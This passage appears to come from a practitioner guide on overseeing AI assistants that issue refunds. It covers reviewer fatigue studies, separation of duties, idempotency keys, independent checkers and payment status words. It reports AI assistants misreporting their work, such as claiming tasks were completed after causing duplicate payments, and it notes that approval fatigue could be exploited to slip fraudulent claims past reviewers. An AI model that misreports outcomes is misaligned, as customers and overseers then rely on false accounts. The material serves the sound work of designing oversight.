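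Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried to design a better display. They ran three studies with 12 people each, and the final version listed what the task required and what the assistant had assumed. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the assistant was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the assistant had followed a reasonable process. These studies were small and involved looking up information online, so they don't settle how to lay out a refund screen, but they suggest that a tidier summary can make reviewers more confident without making them much more accurate.

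Listing assumptions still seems useful if each one comes with a way to check it. A reviewer can check "Assumes that the customer has returned the shoes" against the warehouse record, but would find "The customer is eligible" much harder to question.

### One prepares, another approves

Accountants have long had one person prepare a payment and another approve it, a rule known as separation of duties. A clerk who invents a refund to her own card needs a colleague to approve it. The rule also catches honest mistakes, because the approver isn't already convinced that the refund is right.

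The AI assistant prepares the transaction and a person approves it. The assistant must not be able to approve its own requests or raise its own limit, even if a customer persuades it to try. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for the approver because it reads the same conversation and may make the same mistake. A reviewer who asks the assistant to check its own work is a poor substitute for the same reason.

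A person can also end up both preparing and approving a refund. If a supervisor takes over a chat, promises the customer $300 and enters the refund herself, she has become the preparer, and a colleague should approve it. Separating the two roles achieves little if the approver reads only what the preparer wrote, because only the preparer has then looked at the order.

### Why reviewers approve too readily

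Reviewers who see many correct proposals in a row tend to stop looking closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that this approval fatigue is a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action.

Most of the measurements come from programming, where people check code that an AI agent has written. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Across 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

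Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been right because the code had improved. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most, which looks more like declining attention. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because requests waited longer in the queue. A company that measured only this time could mistake the increase for greater care.

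In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. They planted a hidden error that passed the automatic checks in two of each person's tasks, so they could measure how accurately participants judged the work. Participants left 43 of 71 such errors unfixed, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence that the work was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

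In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory test, but often they only reran the supplied example or told the agent to check its work. In one task, the code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Refund reviewers need a similar test, such as comparing the proposed refund with what the customer paid minus what the company has already returned.

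The participants fixed 39% of the hidden errors. At that rate, the break-even amount in the earlier example rises from $94 to about $190. Reviewing a $150 refund then costs more than it saves until the review improves, though the refund is no safer than before. Refund reviewers might do better than the participants, because checking a refund against a payment record is easier than finding a fault in code. But they might do worse because errors may be rarer in their work. Two thirds of the tasks contained some kind of error, while a refund reviewer may see 49 correct proposals for every wrong one.

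Feedback is the most promising remedy in these studies. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well they had done, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Participants got better at choosing what to check, though they didn't check more often. Practice could account for part of the gain, since no group continued without feedback.

A visible failure may make reviewers more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence at best. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals and showing reviewers the trend in their own approvals alongside later defects, but didn't test any of these.

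Sending fewer cases to reviewers could also help. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes until reaching a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would be 60% reliable by the 45th review. Turan applied the model to 125 actions by a programming agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

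Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so a company can't use the simulation to work out how many refunds a person can review in a day. The simulation does show how having a person review every case could let through more errors than having them review only some. It also suggests a way to commit fraud. Somebody could submit dozens of small, genuine claims and then a false one, when the reviewer is likely to be approving claims without checking them carefully.

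### Live supervision at Alibaba

A supervisor who watches the assistant work, instead of approving each step, has to notice problems in time. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages with manipulative features, such as hidden terms. When supervising, they were less likely to fall for these features in 14 of 16 tasks, mostly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But eight participants said they switched their attention between the agent's plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

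The most detailed evidence from customer service comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 17-day experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI assistant that answered customers in routine chats, while handling other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats without the assistant. The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the experiment.

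Routine chats that the assistant could take made up only 5.8% of the total. Workers could step in at any time, and software handed them chats when a question went beyond the assistant's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers who took over a chat finished it themselves.

The assistant shortened routine chats by about 15%, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. In the other chats, ratings rose by 0.09 points and duration fell by about 2%, apparently because workers had less routine work and so switched away from these customers less often. Across all chats, duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings.

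Wang and colleagues also counted how often customers came back about the same issue within seven days. They found no clear change in their main analysis. Repeat contacts in routine chats rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. When they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the assistant may have left a few more problems unsolved.

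They then compared each chat that the assistant had started with a similar one that a person had handled throughout:

| What happened in the AI chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Software escalated a technical problem | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
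| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 954 | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

The durations here differ from the published percentages because those percentages are coefficients on the logarithm of duration. For example, the published 64.6% for chats that the assistant finished alone corresponds to a reduction of about 48%.

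Workers could rescue a chat that the assistant had handed over because of a technical limit, although it took longer. They did much worse when the assistant handed them a frustrated customer. Those handovers came later in the conversation, and afterwards the workers took less initiative and sent fewer messages (8.9 on average, against 10.0 after technical handovers). Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on customers they thought they couldn't win back.

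The contrast is probably exaggerated. The researchers matched chats by the customer's first message, the type of issue and other characteristics, but the emotional group contains only customers who later became frustrated, while many of the matched customers must have stayed calm. Some of the gap in ratings would therefore appear even if the workers had handled the frustrated customers perfectly. The case for stepping in early is plausible, but the random assignment doesn't prove it because it didn't determine when workers took over.

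The experiment measured service and didn't check whether refunds were correct. Repeat contacts don't reliably show this either, because a customer who receives too much has little reason to come back, and one waiting for a card refund may not know within seven days that it hasn't arrived. This matters because about 73% of the chats the assistant finished alone concerned payments. The system also dates from 2024, and a current assistant might need human help less often.

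An example chat in the appendix shows how a worker can catch an error that the assistant misses. A customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The assistant replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue with it. The worker who took over found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest. Checking the assistant's reply against the refund record might not have caught the error, because the refund of 598 had gone through, so the worker had to look at what the customer had paid.

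### Staffing the queue

The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how many cases exceed the approval limit. If a company handles 1,000 refunds a day and 150 need approval, reviewing them at three minutes each takes seven and a half hours. One person could do that only by reviewing all day without a break, so the company needs at least two. If a billing fault raises the number needing approval to 400, the reviews take 20 hours.

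*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When the queue exceeds that limit, the company should slow the process down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. If it does none of these, each review will probably get shorter. The framework also recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop the assistant, and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and how often reviewers overrule the assistant.

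A low overrule rate could mean that the assistant makes few errors or that the reviewers have stopped checking. A manager can find out which by adding false refund requests to the queue, with the payment blocked in case a reviewer approves one, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. In the earlier example, that range puts the break-even amount between roughly $84 and $112. Telling reviewers afterwards which false requests they missed also gives them the kind of feedback that preceded the improvement in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

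Planted errors and samples are also a better basis for deciding whether to remove an approval step than the assistant's resolution rate. Fin suggests considering removal when that rate has stayed above a threshold for three months for the type of action involved. But a conversation can count as resolved even if the refund is wrong or missing, so the company should look at the error rate in the records instead.

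Companies also have to decide whether reviewing should be a worker's only job. Specialist reviewers might step in sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the assistant has already annoyed. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers on the Alibaba study, recommends giving these specialists extra training, incentives and recognition. Reviewers who also handle ordinary chats keep their knowledge of the job, but they may notice trouble later. Alibaba paid its workers a quality bonus on chats they handled themselves, but Wang and colleagues describe pay for the AI-eligible chats as depending only on volume. Reviewers paid that way to approve refunds earn more if they spend less time checking each one.

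Some transactions return an unknown result, for example because the request timed out. These cases should go to a named person in payments, billing or lost property who can open the system of record. They shouldn't return to the approval queue, because a reviewer might approve a refund again and pay the customer twice. For a refund, the named person looks up the original payment and every refund against it, including pending and failed ones, and compares the amounts, times and destinations with the assistant's request. For a billing correction, the person checks the disputed charge and any linked credits or fees in the ledger. For a found item, the person reads the last entry in the custody log, then checks whether the item is on the shelf. Until the check is finished, nobody should repeat the transaction, and the assistant should tell the customer only that the company is still checking.

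## Reading the result back from the system of record

A person doesn't have to look into every refund request that times out. Software can query the payment processor and settle many of these cases itself, as long as somebody has decided in advance what the record should contain. The read-back has four steps:

1. Write the postcondition before sending the request.
2. Send the request with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognize a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice.
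3. Query the system of record separately, whatever reply the request got.
4. Return "true" if the postcondition holds, "false" if it definitely doesn't, and "unknown" if the record can't settle the question yet.

Suppose a customer returns an $84 pair of boots from a $200 order. The assistant asks the payment processor for a partial refund of $84, and the request times out.

### What the record must show

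The sample refund record in Stripe's *Create a refund*, a page of the payment processor's documentation, has a field for most of the facts that matter here. The postcondition for the boots would be:

| Fact | What must hold | An error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The refund belongs to the $200 charge | A refund on another of her orders |
| Amount | 8400, because Stripe counts in cents | A request for 84, which refunds 84 cents |
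| Currency | US dollars | A charge made in another currency |
| Destination | The card that paid | Money sent to a different card or account |
| Status | One that fits the wording of the message | "Refunded" for a refund that is still pending |
| Count | One more refund than before, and $84 more in total | Two refunds of $84 |

Checking only that a refund exists is a much weaker test. If the customer had a $20 refund on the same order last week, the test would pass even if the processor never received the new request. It would also pass if there were two refunds of $84. The software therefore has to save a list of the existing refunds before it sends the request. Putting the company's own transaction number in the refund's free-text fields also helps distinguish it from a refund that a colleague issued.

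*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks whether AI agents have completed tasks on phones and computers. The system saves the state of the device's storage before the task, and it treats a request for one video as a request for exactly one new video. When an agent recorded three clips in one run, two simpler checkers passed the run, but VeriCUA rejected it after reading the stored files.

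Checking how many times an action happened is easy to forget. In one test task used by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, an assistant had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. But the postcondition they print for this task covers only the account's status and activation date, so it would hold even if the assistant sent two messages or none.

### How a refund gets paid twice

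Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues list four faults that can separate a tool's reply from what happened. For the boots, they would look like this:

- Timeout after dispatch: the processor refunds the $84, but its reply never arrives.
- Delayed visibility: the refund exists, but the query reads a copy of the record that hasn't caught up.
- Partial success: the assistant asks for the price of the boots and the return postage, and the processor refunds only the boots but still replies with a success code.
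- Conflicting change: a colleague refunds the boots by phone after the assistant last looked at the order.

An assistant that treats the timeout as a failure sends the request again, and the customer receives $168. Stripe accepts the second request because it allows several partial refunds on a charge until they add up to the full amount, here $200. Stripe would have rejected a repeat of a full $200 refund because nothing was left to refund, but this limit can't stop a repeat of any refund worth half the charge or less.

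Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, written for developers who use the website builder's payment service, illustrates the same problem with a $25 refund on a $100 order. Wix lets the sender include in each request the amount already refunded on the charge, and rejects the request if that amount is wrong. Both requests for the boots would list $0. Once the first had gone through, the correct amount would be $84, so Wix would reject the second. The amount counts only completed refunds, but Wix also refuses to start a refund while another on the same charge is pending.

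For this to work, the retry must repeat the original $0. If the software looks up the total again and sends $84, the second refund will go through. Wix also says developers can leave the figure out if they query the total immediately before refunding. Leaving it out is risky after a timeout, because the first request may still be on its way when the query runs.

An idempotency key protects against repeats of one request, but it doesn't stop a colleague from issuing the same refund by phone, because that is a separate request with its own key or none. Stating the amount already refunded in each new refund request can prevent both kinds of duplicate.

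### What makes a second attempt safe

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, argue that a retry is justified in only two situations. Either the receiving system guarantees that a repeat with the same key will have no second effect, or there is proof that the first attempt has ended without effect and can't run later. An empty query result establishes neither. For the boots, the customer would end up with these amounts:

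| What happened to the first request | Retry with the original key | Retry with a new key | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed and is over | $84 | $84 | $0 |
| It is still on its way | $84 | $168 | $84 |
| It ran, but the query read an old copy | $84 | $168 | $84 |

A retry with a new key pays the right amount only if the first request failed, and the assistant can't tell whether it did. Liu and colleagues therefore count such a retry as unjustified even when it happens to pay the right amount.

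In Li's simulated services, assistants caused duplicates in 28% of the runs with a fault when only a few services accepted keys. When every service accepted them, the rate fell to 4%, and the models attached a key in 98% of runs without special instructions. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key of a delayed request caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In two cases, a model made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action ran twice.

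Some models also choose badly between keys. Liu and colleagues showed models a valid key alongside an invalid one and varied only the invalid key's description. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered safely in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, got all 40 right under every label. The tasks were software jobs such as filing an issue, but a refund system doesn't need to leave this choice to a model either. The company's own software can create one key for each approved refund, store it before sending the request, and attach it to every attempt.

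How long keys last depends on the provider. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, keys in the first version of its interface can disappear once they are 24 hours old, and reusing one after it disappears starts a new request. Lead Bank's *Idempotent Requests* gives 48 hours. If a refund times out at 6 p.m. on Friday and somebody picks up the case at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the old key may no longer prevent a second refund.

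Error messages can also be misleading. *Idempotent requests*, from the billing software company Chargebee, describes a conflict error that the sender gets when another request is still in progress, with a recommended number of seconds to wait. That error doesn't mean that the request in progress has failed. Stripe stores its first response to a key and returns it for every repeat, even if it was a server error. Repeated errors therefore add no evidence, and only the refund record can show whether the customer got her money.

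### Stale copies and waiting

If the provider doesn't accept keys, the software can wait before it decides that a refund is missing. Li proves that no amount of checking makes this completely safe unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed before it runs. Suppose an assistant always retries within time T of a timeout if it finds no refund, and the records it reads lag by λ. If the original request runs more than T + λ after the timeout, the assistant sees the same thing before retrying as if the request had been lost, so it will retry and both requests will go through.

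With a known limit Δ, the software can wait for Δ + λ and then read the record. If a processor guaranteed to drop any request it hadn't started within two minutes, and its records lagged by up to three, a query after five minutes would settle the matter. Few providers publish such a limit. Li tested what happens without one, using delays of between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Approach | Runs in which the action happened exactly once | Average time per run |
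|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Model can use keys, no added wait | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Li chose the spread of delays, so results with a real processor could be much better or worse. When every delay was 90 seconds, a two-minute wait was enough in 99% of runs. In 123 of the main experiment's runs with a delayed request, the assistant chose to wait at least a minute before retrying, and all 123 ended with a duplicate. In nearly all of these, the assistant had waited for the records' published lag, counting from the error. That doesn't help if the request itself hasn't run yet.

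Checking a stale copy can lead to a duplicate even when the request ran immediately. Among assistants that lost a reply and checked before retrying, 13.4% caused a duplicate when the records lagged, compared with 0.8% when they were up to date. The software should therefore look up the charge directly in the current record, if the provider offers that, rather than use search pages, which often lag.

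The stronger models caused fewer duplicates on services with no way to check whether an action had gone through (13%) than on comparable services with one (28% to 31%). They passed 87% of the cases they couldn't check to a human operator, but when they could check, they took an empty result to mean that the action hadn't gone through.

### Testing the check before a retry

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combined checking and keys in a wrapper, a layer of software around the tool call. They ran 300 simulations with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. Half used the wrapper, and the other half instructed the model to retry failed calls without checking or keys. The two tasks were the customer activation and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the chance of a timeout was 35% and the chance of delayed visibility was 25%.

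| Fault level | Customer task, duplicates without wrapper | With wrapper | Invoice task, duplicates without wrapper | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

Each percentage comes from 25 runs. The paper reports a significant reduction in every setting, but by its own figures only four of the six comparisons reach the usual 5% threshold. All six show a reduction, so the wrapper very probably helped. However, the comparison is with an assistant that was instructed to behave badly. The wrapper also added checking and keys at the same time, so these runs can't show how much each contributed.

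Li later tested checking before a retry, without the keys, on newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 caused duplicates in 23% of runs with or without the check. With the check, GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate rose from 20% to 22%, while the rate for a weaker model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, fell from 40% to 35%. The stronger models were already checking for themselves, and most of their remaining duplicates came from faults that an immediate check can't detect.

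In a separate run of the customer task, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared three versions of their assistant. Retrying without checking succeeded about 58% of the time, checking and then retrying 72%, and checking without retrying 80%. The duplicate rates were about 42%, 28% and 20%. The paper doesn't state how many runs this comparison used, so the eight-point gap between the two checking versions may be due to chance. Still, checking without an automatic retry is a sensible default for refunds when there's no valid key, because the company can pay a missing refund an hour later but may never recover a duplicate.

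The version that never retried still caused duplicates in a fifth of its runs. It reported a failure to the model whenever it couldn't confirm success, and the model probably called the tool again. If so, the word the check returns matters a good deal.

### Where the published algorithm goes wrong

The wrapper's algorithm sends the request and looks at the reply. It returns success after a success reply and failure after a definite error. If the reply is unclear, it waits and checks the record. A "true" result ends the process, "false" makes it send the request again, and "unknown" makes it go round the loop once more. When the loop runs out, it returns failure. Used before an outcome message, this has several faults:

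- It accepts a success reply without checking the record. If the processor refunded the boots but not the postage and replied with a success code, the customer would hear that she was getting both.
- It returns failure when the truth is unknown. The assistant may then tell the customer that her refund failed, or request it again.
- As printed, it never reads the result of its last retry. The experiments allowed one retry, so the algorithm would send the second request, possibly pay the $84, and return failure.
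- It treats every "false" as permission to repeat the whole request. If the processor had refunded $48 by mistake, another $84 under a new key would bring the total to $132.

The key can also let a duplicate refund through or block a valid one. The wrapper computes it from the assistant's identifier, the type of action, the details of the request and the time, rounded down to a fixed interval. If the interval is one hour, a request sent at 10:59 and repeated at 11:01 gets two different keys, so the processor pays twice. The same thing happens if another assistant takes over the case and repeats the request, or if somebody rewords the reason for the refund. But if the customer returned two $84 pairs of boots from the same order and the assistant sent two identical refund requests within the same hour, both would have the same key and the processor would ignore the second.

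### A corrected version

This version returns a result that the company can rely on before it writes to the customer:

1. Save the approved refund, its postcondition, the refunds already on the charge and one random key.
2. Send the request with that key.
3. After any reply, or none, query the processor for every refund on the charge.
4. If every part of the postcondition holds, return true.
5. If the record shows a wrong amount, a second refund or any other mismatch, return false and send nothing more.
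6. If the processor confirms that the request has failed for good and paid nothing, return false. Any new attempt is then a new transaction with its own key.
7. If there is no refund and no such confirmation, the result is still unknown. If the key is still valid, send the identical request again with the same key and go back to step 3. Without a valid key, wait for the known limit to pass and query again. If there is still no refund, return false.
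8. If there is no known limit, or the time allowed for checking runs out, return unknown and pass the case to a person.

Many of the software libraries that connect to a processor retry automatically after a timeout without reporting it to the assistant. In Li's tests, these hidden retries cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. A company should switch them off or make sure they reuse the key.

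Suppose the refund request for the boots goes out at 10:00:00 and times out at 10:00:30. The query finds no refund, so the software sends the identical request with the same key. The processor reports success, and a second query finds one refund of 8400 cents on the right charge. The result is true once the status and the other fields also match. If the original request finally arrives at 10:01:30, the processor recognizes the key and the total stays at $84.

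### Keeping the checker independent

Whoever compares the record with the postcondition shouldn't start from the assistant's account of what it did. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that operate desktop software. When the main agent reports that it has finished, a separate checker starts with the original task and read-only access to the computer's files and databases. It doesn't see the main agent's messages, plan or reasons for thinking the task is done.

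In one case, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the checker looked in the calendar's own database and found only 8. Yang and colleagues have the checker reject evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. In a refund case, a "refund sent" note that the assistant wrote in the support ticket would be the equivalent of that file. The checker should get the details of the approved refund and read-only access to the payment processor, but nothing from the chat.

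Hiding the agent's account from the checker doesn't prevent it from making the same mistake. Of 76 imperfect results that reached it, the checker passed 68. Most of these contained wrong values or reasoning errors, and the checker tended to read the source as the agent had and reach the same wrong answer. Only 14 were failures it was built to catch, such as a file saved in the wrong place. A refund checker can avoid much of this by comparing the record with the approved amount instead of recalculating it from the return policy. It will then miss a refund that somebody approved in error, which is the reviewer's job to catch.

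Sun and colleagues distinguish what a screen shows, such as an order page marked "Refunded", from what the system has stored. In VeriCUA, an agent's claim can suggest where to look, but it isn't enough to prove that a requirement has been met.

On a live machine, VeriCUA marks a requirement as met if one reading of stored data confirms it, but marks it as unmet only if two separate checks show that it wasn't met. Otherwise, the result is unknown. The higher standard for "unmet" makes sense for refunds, because wrongly concluding that a refund wasn't issued can lead to a second payment. However, two queries of the same stale copy shouldn't count as separate checks.

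VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the false completion reports in its three live test environments. On Android phones, giving it access to files and databases as well as screens raised the share of runs on which it could reach a verdict from 45% to 82%, with no increase in wrong passes. Its verdicts were correct 95% of the time.

The method is slow, taking about 100 seconds per check, and Sun and colleagues consider it better suited to sorting training data than to interactive use. Much of that time goes to working out what to check in an unfamiliar app. A company already knows where its refund records are, so it can check them faster with a fixed query and a few comparisons in ordinary code, without a model.

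### When to pass the case to a person

A person needs to step in straight away if the record shows two refunds or the wrong amount, because more automatic requests could make things worse. The same applies when records contradict each other, for example if the list of refunds is empty but the refundable balance on the charge has fallen from $200 to $116.

If the record is empty, the company can wait a little longer. It might let the software query the record for one minute while the customer is in the chat, then tell her that it is still checking, and continue the queries for an hour before a person takes over. If the key will expire sooner than that, the person should get the case before it does, while it is still safe to repeat the request.

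The software should make this handover by rule, because the assistant often won't ask for help. When Li's assistants caused a duplicate, they reported the task as completed in 90% of runs, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain.

Promising the assistant a safety check can make this worse. One of the wrappers Li tested told the model that it would check the record before allowing any identical retry. When requests were delayed, GPT-6 Sol then passed 3% of cases to a person, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The promised check couldn't detect a request that was still in progress. Telling the model only that the outcome was unknown would have been safer.

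## Refunds: requested, pending, posted or failed

A refund can fully satisfy its postcondition in the processor's record days before it appears on the customer's card statement, and a few such refunds never appear there. What a company can truthfully tell the customer depends on how far the money has got, but processors use the same status words for different stages.

### How a card payment travels

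Suppose that a customer buys a $120 coat with a credit card. Her payment goes through five stages:

1. Authorization: the card issuer, which is the customer's bank, confirms that the card can cover $120 and sets the amount aside. She sees a pending charge.
2. Capture: the shop tells its processor to take the money, often when it ships the coat.
3. Clearing: the processor sends the details of the sale through a card network, such as Visa, to the issuer.
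4. Settlement: the issuer pays through the network, and the money reaches the shop's side.
5. Posting: the issuer enters the $120 on her account as a completed purchase.

A refund travels the same route in the other direction. The shop sends a request to its processor, which passes it to the network, and the issuer posts a credit. *Refund Authorization*, by the German payment company Unzer, describes a newer step in which the issuer approves or declines each refund in real time.

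A payment processor may list a refund as "pending" before it has sent anything, while a bank may use the same word for a credit that will post shortly. An assistant that has read only the processor's record can't tell whether the bank shows a pending credit.

### Cancelling before capture

If the customer changes her mind before the shop captures the payment, the shop has to cancel the payment because there is nothing to refund. Two large payment processors give this rule, Stripe in *Refund and cancel payments* and Adyen in *Refund*. The pending charge then disappears from her account, and no credit appears. If an assistant tells her to look for a $120 credit, she won't find one and may end up disputing a charge that no longer exists.

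The same thing can happen after capture, because Stripe turns some refunds issued soon after the sale into reversals, which remove the original charge from the statement instead of adding a separate credit. The record still contains a refund for $120, so a check of the amount and status would pass. Only the refund's type, "reversal", shows that it would be wrong to tell the customer to look for a credit.

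The shop therefore has to know whether it has captured the payment, but its systems may show different statuses. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Auth at Adyen, Capturing at Gravy, settled in Civi straggler* is a bug report about a fraudulent payment with a different status in each of three systems. A colleague couldn't refund it in Gravy, the middle system, and the report suggests cancelling it at Adyen. When a shop doesn't know whether it has captured a payment, Adyen lets it request a reversal, which works in either case. The assistant should wait for the outcome before describing what the customer will see.

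### Stripe's five statuses

Stripe's *The Refund object* lists the refund statuses as pending, requires action, succeeded, failed and canceled. A separate field shows why a refund is pending. According to Stripe's *Adds a field explaining why refunds are pending* (2025), the refund may be processing, the original payment may not have settled yet, or the shop's Stripe balance may be too low to cover the refund.

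If a shop's balance is too low to cover a card refund, Stripe holds the refund as pending until the shop has enough money in its account. If that takes more than 45 days, the refund fails. An assistant that sees only "pending" might tell the customer to allow her bank 5–10 business days, even though the shop hasn't funded the refund and her bank has received nothing.

A refund can be marked "succeeded" before the money reaches the customer. Stripe estimates that the customer will see the credit 5–10 business days after the shop starts the refund, depending on the bank. A refund can also fail after it has been marked "succeeded". This can happen when the bank can't credit the account and returns the money, which can take up to 30 days. Stripe provides a card for testing software that produces a refund that starts as "succeeded" and later changes to "failed".

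Stripe records one of seven reasons for a failure, and they call for different responses:

| Stripe's reason | What happened | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Expired or canceled card, or lost or stolen card | The card could not take the refund | Agree on another way to pay |
| Insufficient funds | The shop's own balance stayed too low for over 45 days | Pay another way and admit that the shop caused the delay |
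| Charge disputed while the refund was pending | The customer also asked her bank for the money | Answer the dispute instead of refunding again |
| Merchant request | The shop stopped the refund | Find out who stopped it and whether the customer is still owed the money |
| Declined, or unknown | A financial partner refused it, or Stripe has no reason to give | Agree on another way to pay |

A person can cancel some card refunds, but only in Stripe's dashboard and only for a short time that Stripe doesn't specify. An assistant using Stripe's programming interface therefore can't take back a card refund it has just made. Stripe can also email the customer about a refund automatically if the shop has turned that option on. A shop that holds back its assistant's message until after the read-back should check this setting, because the customer may otherwise get Stripe's email first.

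### Adyen's sequence of notices

Adyen answers a refund request with the status "received" and a reference number, which confirm only that Adyen has the request. According to Adyen's *Outcome of a refund*, a card terminal's reply to a refund request in a shop also confirms only that Adyen has the request.

Adyen later sends a notice called REFUND, with a field called "success" that is either true or false. False means Adyen's checks have stopped the refund, for example because the shop hasn't captured the payment or has already refunded all of it. True means the checks passed and Adyen has sent the request to the card network, but the customer's bank may not have done anything yet.

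Adyen can send two further notices after a "true". REFUND_FAILED means the card network has rejected the refund, which can happen several days later. For some other payment methods, including bank transfers, REFUNDED_REVERSED means the money has come back to the shop's Adyen account, perhaps because the customer had closed her own account.

After a REFUND_FAILED notice, Adyen can usually fix the problem so that the customer still gets the money. A shop that sends a check straight away may therefore pay twice. Adyen's *CAPTURE_FAILED and REFUND_FAILED reasons* advises shops to take no action after a technical fault and to contact Adyen if the fault remains after 10 days. Other rejections are final, and the shop has to agree on another payment method with the customer.

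For the major card brands, Adyen also asks the issuer to authorize the refund first. If the issuer approves, the refund appears on the customer's account immediately, much sooner than Stripe's estimate. If the issuer declines, Adyen still tries to send the refund. However, Adyen has run a pilot in which a decline stops the refund, and announced that this would become the default in 2026, so a shop should confirm which rule applies to its account. At Unzer, a decline is final unless the issuer's response code allows a retry.

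Adyen may give a detailed reason for a failed refund, but it warns shops not to show this to customers because someone could misuse it. A model that can read the whole notice might repeat the reason in the chat, so the shop's software should give the model only an approved explanation.

### One word at several companies

When a refund is marked "failed" at Stripe, Stripe has already returned the money to the shop, which needs to send the customer a new payment. When one is marked "failed" at Adyen, the shop may just need to wait. A reversal at Stripe removes the customer's charge, but Adyen's REFUNDED_REVERSED status means the customer did not get the money.

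The meaning of "succeeded" also varies between providers. Firmhouse's *RefundStatus*, written for developers who use its subscription software, defines it as settled to the customer. Yuno's *Unreferenced Refund Status*, which covers refunds with no link to an earlier payment, defines it as final and delivered to the destination, and gives card refunds that Yuno routes through Stripe as an example. But a Stripe card refund can still fail after succeeding, so an assistant that relied on Yuno's definition could wrongly tell a customer that the refund was final. Mollie's *Add payment and refund webhook events to the Webhooks API* doesn't include "succeeded" and lists "refunded" instead, after "queued", "pending" and "processing".

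A shop's own software can fail to show that a refund later failed. The ticketing company Spektrix uses Adyen for payments, and its system displays every refund as successful even if the refund later fails at Adyen. Spektrix emails notice of the failures to people its client has named. An assistant that looked up the order would still see the refund marked as successful, and would tell the customer so each time she asked.

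According to a developer's report, Heptapod's *Asynchronous Stripe refund fails to update the payment amount*, Stripe adds a refund to the charge's refunded total while the refund is still pending. That total can therefore be misleading, so the read-back should take the status from the refund itself.

### What the assistant may say

A company can write its permitted statements in advance and let software choose one from the record. These suit the $120 coat:

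| State | Processor's record | Customer's bank | May say | May not say | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Adyen's "received", or no confirmed refund yet | The purchase | "We've requested your $120 refund" | "We've sent it" | The read-back or Adyen's REFUND notice |
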